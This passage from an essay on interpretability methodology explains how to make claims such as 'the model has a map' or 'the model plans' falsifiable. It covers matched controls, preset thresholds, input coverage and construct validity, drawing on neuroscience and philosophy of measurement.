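- The intervention and its predicted effect: what the team will change, how strongly, and how the output should respond. Only claims about decoding can do without one.
- The threshold: how large the score or effect must be.
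- The range of inputs: which inputs the claim covers, and how the test inputs differ from those used to fit the probe or map.
- The result that would count as failure, and the results that would leave the question open.

Interventions need a matched control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies whether models' explanations draw on what influenced their decisions, proposes a subtraction:

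specificity = Δ(*I<sub>C</sub>*) − Δ(*I*<sub>0</sub>).

Δ(*I<sub>C</sub>*) is the effect of an intervention that includes the variable under test. Δ(*I*<sub>0</sub>) is the effect of a control intervention that matches it as closely as possible but leaves out that variable. Suppose injecting a "rabbit" feature changes the last word of 45% of couplets, and injecting an unrelated direction of the same size changes 38%. Only the 7-percentage-point difference is evidence about "rabbit". No control matches in every respect, so the paper also calls for researchers to check the remaining differences separately.

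A claim must state which inputs it covers, because two explanations can agree on all the data a team uses. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men. Tests on similar data could not distinguish the two explanations, so the team has to include sentences about female doctors or male teachers.

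*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a team that sets a numerical threshold in advance and misses it can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. It adds that three of its own most useful results came from clear failures of this kind. Near misses still need a rule, because every measured rate is uncertain. For example, a claim could count as supported if the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold, refuted if the whole interval lies below it, and undecided otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, Ma and Rui's result for the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B would be undecided because its interval runs from 48% to 78%, though testing more prompts could settle it.

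### What each kind of evidence leaves open

A team can fill in the whole checklist and still draw too strong a conclusion from a result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, look for these gaps by comparing interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers have made similar mistakes for longer. They begin with a general warning that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results when researchers change how they corrupt the input. Five questions follow:

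- Which object explains the behaviour? It might be a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode what an animal's task requires even after they exclude every neuron that is selective for it.
- Does the system use the information? Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.
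- What does the component do? Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, yet a bird with permanent damage there soon sings again. The sudden change also disturbs regions downstream, so the immediate effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region does.
- How do the components depend on one another? When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor-planning area, its activity recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
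- What stays the same across conditions? In language models, an algorithm can persist through training while the components that carry it out change.

An experiment on Gemma3 27B closely parallels the mouse experiment. The model stopped rhyming only when Maar and colleagues blocked both the line break and the last word of the first line. If they had blocked only the line break, they might have concluded that it held nothing useful. A null result from removing one component therefore refutes the claim that this component is necessary, but not the claim that the network uses the information.

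Positive results from removal also have limits. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to an attention head just because removing the head disrupts a behaviour, restoring it brings the behaviour back, and a probe can decode something from it. The paper calls for matched interventions first. A head could meet all three conditions even if the decoded information doesn't affect the behaviour, because the head may also carry other information that does.

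### A minimum test for each sense

| Sense | Minimum test | Strongest rival explanation | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable state | A stated kind of probe predicts the state on new inputs better than it does from the raw input or an untrained network | The state was just as easy to read from the input | The probe doesn't beat these baselines by the stated margin |
| Causal state | Replacing the state with another gives the output that the new state requires, far more often than a matched irrelevant edit | The edit changes the output through a direction unrelated to the state | The output doesn't follow the new state, or follows it no more often than after the irrelevant edit |
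| Dynamics | From an edited state, the network's internal prediction of the next state is right for several different actions | The network has memorised common sequences | Predictions fail for unfamiliar sequences, although the edited state is in place |
| Anticipation | A probe predicts a later output better than an equally powerful predictor that sees only the text so far | The later output is easy to guess from the text | The probe does no better than the text-only predictor |
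| Goal-conditioned computation | Replacing a represented goal changes the outcome and makes the earlier steps suit the new one | The edit acts only on the outcome, or changes the general topic | The outcome changes, but the earlier steps suit it no better than before |
| Look-ahead | Changing the represented consequence of a later step changes the first action, including in unfamiliar arrangements | A learned pattern links the whole arrangement to a first action | The first action ignores the changed consequence, or responds only in familiar arrangements |
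| Search | Reversing the order of two options' predicted outcomes reverses the choice between them | Separate pattern detectors favour each option, with no comparison of outcomes | The choice doesn't follow the new order |

The tests for decodable state and anticipation add a comparison to the bare definitions, because without one these claims would be almost impossible to refute. For example, the network that counts in twos meets the bare definition of anticipation but would fail the test in the table.

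The dynamics test starts from an edited state so that the network can't get the answer from the history of moves. Researchers also need to confirm that the edit worked, because otherwise a network with good dynamics could fail by starting from the wrong state, as some of the taxi networks seem to have done.

The test for search is the hardest to run, because researchers must find each option's predicted outcome and change it separately. If they can't find the outcomes, they should report that search is untested, not that it has been refuted.

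### Two loose claims, rewritten

Neither "the model has a map of the city" nor "the model plans its sentences" specifies what evidence would count against it, though both sound like findings. In the hypothetical examples below, the first claim is about a network trained on written directions through a city, and the second is about a language model that continues children's stories. All the numbers are invented.

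| To fix in advance | "The model has a map of the city" | "The model plans its sentences" |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Dynamics, one turn at a time | Goal-conditioned computation |
| Variables | The current junction (one of 2,000) and the junction each turn leads to | The noun that will end the sentence (one of 40) |
| Readout | A linear probe at layer 12, trained on 50,000 routes | One direction per noun, at layer 20, at the full stop before the sentence |
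| Controls | An untrained network, and random edits of the same size | Random edits of the same size, and a second noun on the same topic |
| Intervention | Replace the current junction with another, then supply a turn | Replace the direction for the original noun with that for a new one |
| Predicted effect | The probe finds the junction that this turn leads to from the new position | The sentence ends in the new noun, and the words before it suit that noun |
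| Threshold | 80% of edits, with random edits succeeding less than 10% of the time | The new noun ends 50% of sentences, with random edits producing it less than 10% of the time, and the earlier words suit it in 65% |
| Inputs | 500 ordinary new routes and 500 with a detour | 1,000 new story openings, with sentences of at least eight words |
| Failure | The 95% interval lies below 80% for either kind of route, or random edits succeed 10% of the time or more | Either 95% interval lies below its threshold, or random edits produce the noun 10% of the time or more |

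The claim also needs a separate measure of whether the new sentence "suits" the new noun. An unedited copy of the model receives only that sentence, without its last word, and chooses between the new noun and another on the same topic, such as "boat" and "harbour". Each noun is the target as often as it is the alternative, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Because both nouns are on the same topic, a general shift towards the sea wouldn't count as preparation for "boat".

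Suppose the probe finds the current junction on 97% of new routes, with or without a detour. The edits succeed on 91% of ordinary routes but only 34% of routes with a detour (95% interval 30% to 38%). The map claim has then failed, and the team can't attribute this to a lost position if the probe confirms that each edit put the new junction in place. They can still report the interesting result that the network tracks its position and updates it correctly on ordinary routes. But the 97% shows only that the position can be read from the network, so it doesn't support the claim about dynamics.

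Suppose the new noun ends 72% of the edited sentences, well above the threshold, but the unedited copy picks that noun over the alternative only 52% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 55%. This would refute the sentence claim, because something at the full stop can determine the last word, but the model doesn't prepare for that word on the way to it. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar result in couplets.

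The team might now try layer 18 and find that the earlier words suit the noun 70% of the time. *What Would Falsify It?* describes trying one method after another until one works as a search, and says that the eventual success is not evidence. That is slightly too strict, but the success is certainly weaker evidence than it looks. The team can fix this by testing layer 18 once on new story openings and reporting the earlier failure.

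### The case for open concepts

Psychologists have argued about strict definitions for most of a century, and many came to distrust them. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) wrote that the softer areas of psychology usually can't give rigorous operational definitions because of the nature of the subject, not because psychologists are lazy. He described three ways a concept can be open: researchers can keep adding indicators of it, each indicator is only probably linked to it, and it gets its meaning from its role in a theory because nobody yet knows what it is made of.

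The term "world model" is open in all three ways. Researchers have added tests of compression and inductive bias to the original probes. The first linear probes missed Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Most definitions describe what a world model does but not how a network would build one.

In *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, an interview with the editor Jon Sutton (2025), the philosopher Uljana Feest defends provisional definitions. Her example is implicit memory. Under some conditions, people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which measure memory indirectly. Psychologists provisionally defined a new kind of memory by the priming tests, then learned more about it and could develop other tests. If they had waited for a complete definition, they would have had nothing to study.

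This is a good argument against fixing the meaning of "world model" permanently, but a team still needs to fix it for each experiment. Meehl criticised vague language as well as what he called "fake operationism". He complained that theories in soft psychology tend to fade away without anyone refuting them. Journals were full of work on "level of aspiration", for example, when he was a student in the late 1930s and early 1940s. By the 1970s many textbooks didn't mention it, although nobody had shown that it was wrong or built it into a larger theory.

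Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over the psychologists Meehl wrote about, because they can inspect every weight. In a network trained to play Sokoban, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced look-ahead to particular kernels. Definitions based on structure may therefore come sooner for neural networks than they did for personality traits.

Hu and colleagues warn against using their own principles as a "static checklist", because answering one question can show that an earlier question was badly posed. The same applies to the checklist above. It is meant for claims that a team wants others to believe, and would hinder a team that is still exploring. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that even if some results are too hard to assess by any common standard, guidelines can require minimum practices and, where a team can't follow them, an estimate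 of how uncertain the claim is.

### One measurement is not the whole concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it. People measure a room with a ruler but the distance to the moon with light, so he held that "length" is strictly two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) sets out the standard objections. Even if everyone agreed to define length by one metal bar in Paris, that definition wouldn't capture all we mean by length. And if a measurement completely defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the measurement is valid.

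If "a model of grammar" meant only that a linear probe identifies parts of speech with more than 90% accuracy, Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo would contain one. The fact that its upper layers had learned nothing would not count against the claim.

The philosopher Carl Hempel added that a separate concept for every measurement would break science into unmanageable pieces. Bridgman did allow two methods to share a name if they gave the same results wherever both applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the potter Josiah Wedgwood to show why this overlap matters. Wedgwood's kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers, so he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. He later used the expansion of silver to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, which gave 21,877°F for one furnace. The chemist John Daniell objected to some of the results because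 silver melts soon after it glows bright red, at a far lower temperature than Wedgwood's scale implied.

Interpretability researchers similarly extend their concepts when they move from Othello, where they can check every square, to language models, where nobody can list the true states of the world. Before relying on a new test for language models, they should check whether it agrees with older tests on small networks they already understand.

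Psychologists call the general problem construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes to solve it for language models with nomological networks, which Meehl and Lee Cronbach introduced in 1955. A nomological network is a web of expected relations between a concept, its measurements and other concepts. For example, under one theory of human abilities, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence.

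Researchers would first write down how scores on different tasks should relate, then design the individual tests. Across many models, they would check whether the scores that should correlate do (convergent analysis) and whether the scores that should be unrelated are (discriminant analysis). The same approach could work for planning in verse. Suppose researchers can change some models' rhymes by intervening at the line break. If "planning" names one thing, those models should also choose words before the rhyme that suit the new one, and they should rhyme worse when researchers block every position that carries the plan. Their scores should not merely reflect how predictable the couplets are. If the results don't fit this pattern, researchers should split the concept.

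Freiesleben prefers this approach to one that requires a capability to exist inside the model and cause its scores, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess "reasoning". His argument is stronger for benchmarks than for the claims considered here. Look-ahead and causal states are by definition internal to a network, so correlations between scores can't replace interventions. Several tests also add little if they share a weakness, as when two probes with the same labels could both be reading the input.

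When the tests conflict, it may be unclear whether the theory or the measurement is wrong. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first. If supporters of a claim about planning always blamed the test, they could dismiss any failure, so they need an independent check of the test. They can get one by running it on a network built to look ahead. If the test finds look-ahead in that network but not in the one under study, the test is much harder to blame.

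### Arbitrary thresholds and ideas that survive

A team can choose a threshold with the rival explanation in mind, although any exact figure will look arbitrary, since nothing important changes between, say, 79% and 81%. In the sentence example, guessing gives 50%, so a threshold of 65% requires a clear improvement on chance. The team should also report the measured rate and its uncertainty interval, so that readers who prefer a different threshold can apply it. The claim then becomes one of degree, about whether the words before the noun suit it slightly, strongly or not at all.

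Predicting a pattern is often better than predicting a single number. Meehl recommended predicting numerical values where possible and otherwise orderings or the shapes of curves, since many wrong theories can correctly predict that two groups will differ. Suppose a network playing Sokoban extends its planned route by one square each time it runs its layers. A wall six squares along the route should then take about twice as long to affect the first push as a wall three squares along. A network that recognised the whole arrangement at once would not be expected to show this delay, so the prediction could fail even without a threshold for success.

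Refuting a narrow claim doesn't refute the broad idea behind it, as the search for a board in Othello-GPT showed. But repeated failures do count against the broad idea if its supporters say how likely each test was to succeed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model plans, and they name three independent tests. Each has a 60% chance of detecting planning if it is there and a 10% chance of a false positive if it isn't. After three negative results, the probability that the model plans is

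(0.5 × 0.4<sup>3</sup>) / (0.5 × 0.4<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.08.

Supporters can reply that the tests were much less likely to detect planning, but then a success would also have been weaker evidence, unless false positives were rarer too. If they can't name any test that would probably succeed, "the model plans" isn't yet a finding, though it may still be a useful direction for research.

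### Reporting the result without the word

Researchers can avoid much of the argument by describing what they found before they name it. The invented result about sentences could read: "Changing one direction at the previous full stop changed the last noun in 72% of sentences, but the words before it suited the new noun no better than chance." Readers could then accept the experiment and still disagree about whether it shows planning, because some count any early influence on a later word as planning and others also require the words before it to prepare for it.

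If a paper describes its result plainly and never mentions planning, other researchers may not find it, and studies that share no vocabulary are harder to compare. Verbs such as "encodes" and "computes" can also bring back the overstatement that the team removed by dropping the noun. A title can keep the word "planning" if it also specifies which sense is meant and which cases the claim covers, as in "Goal-conditioned planning of rhymes in English couplets". A later experiment on the same model and the same kind of couplets could then show that the title is wrong.
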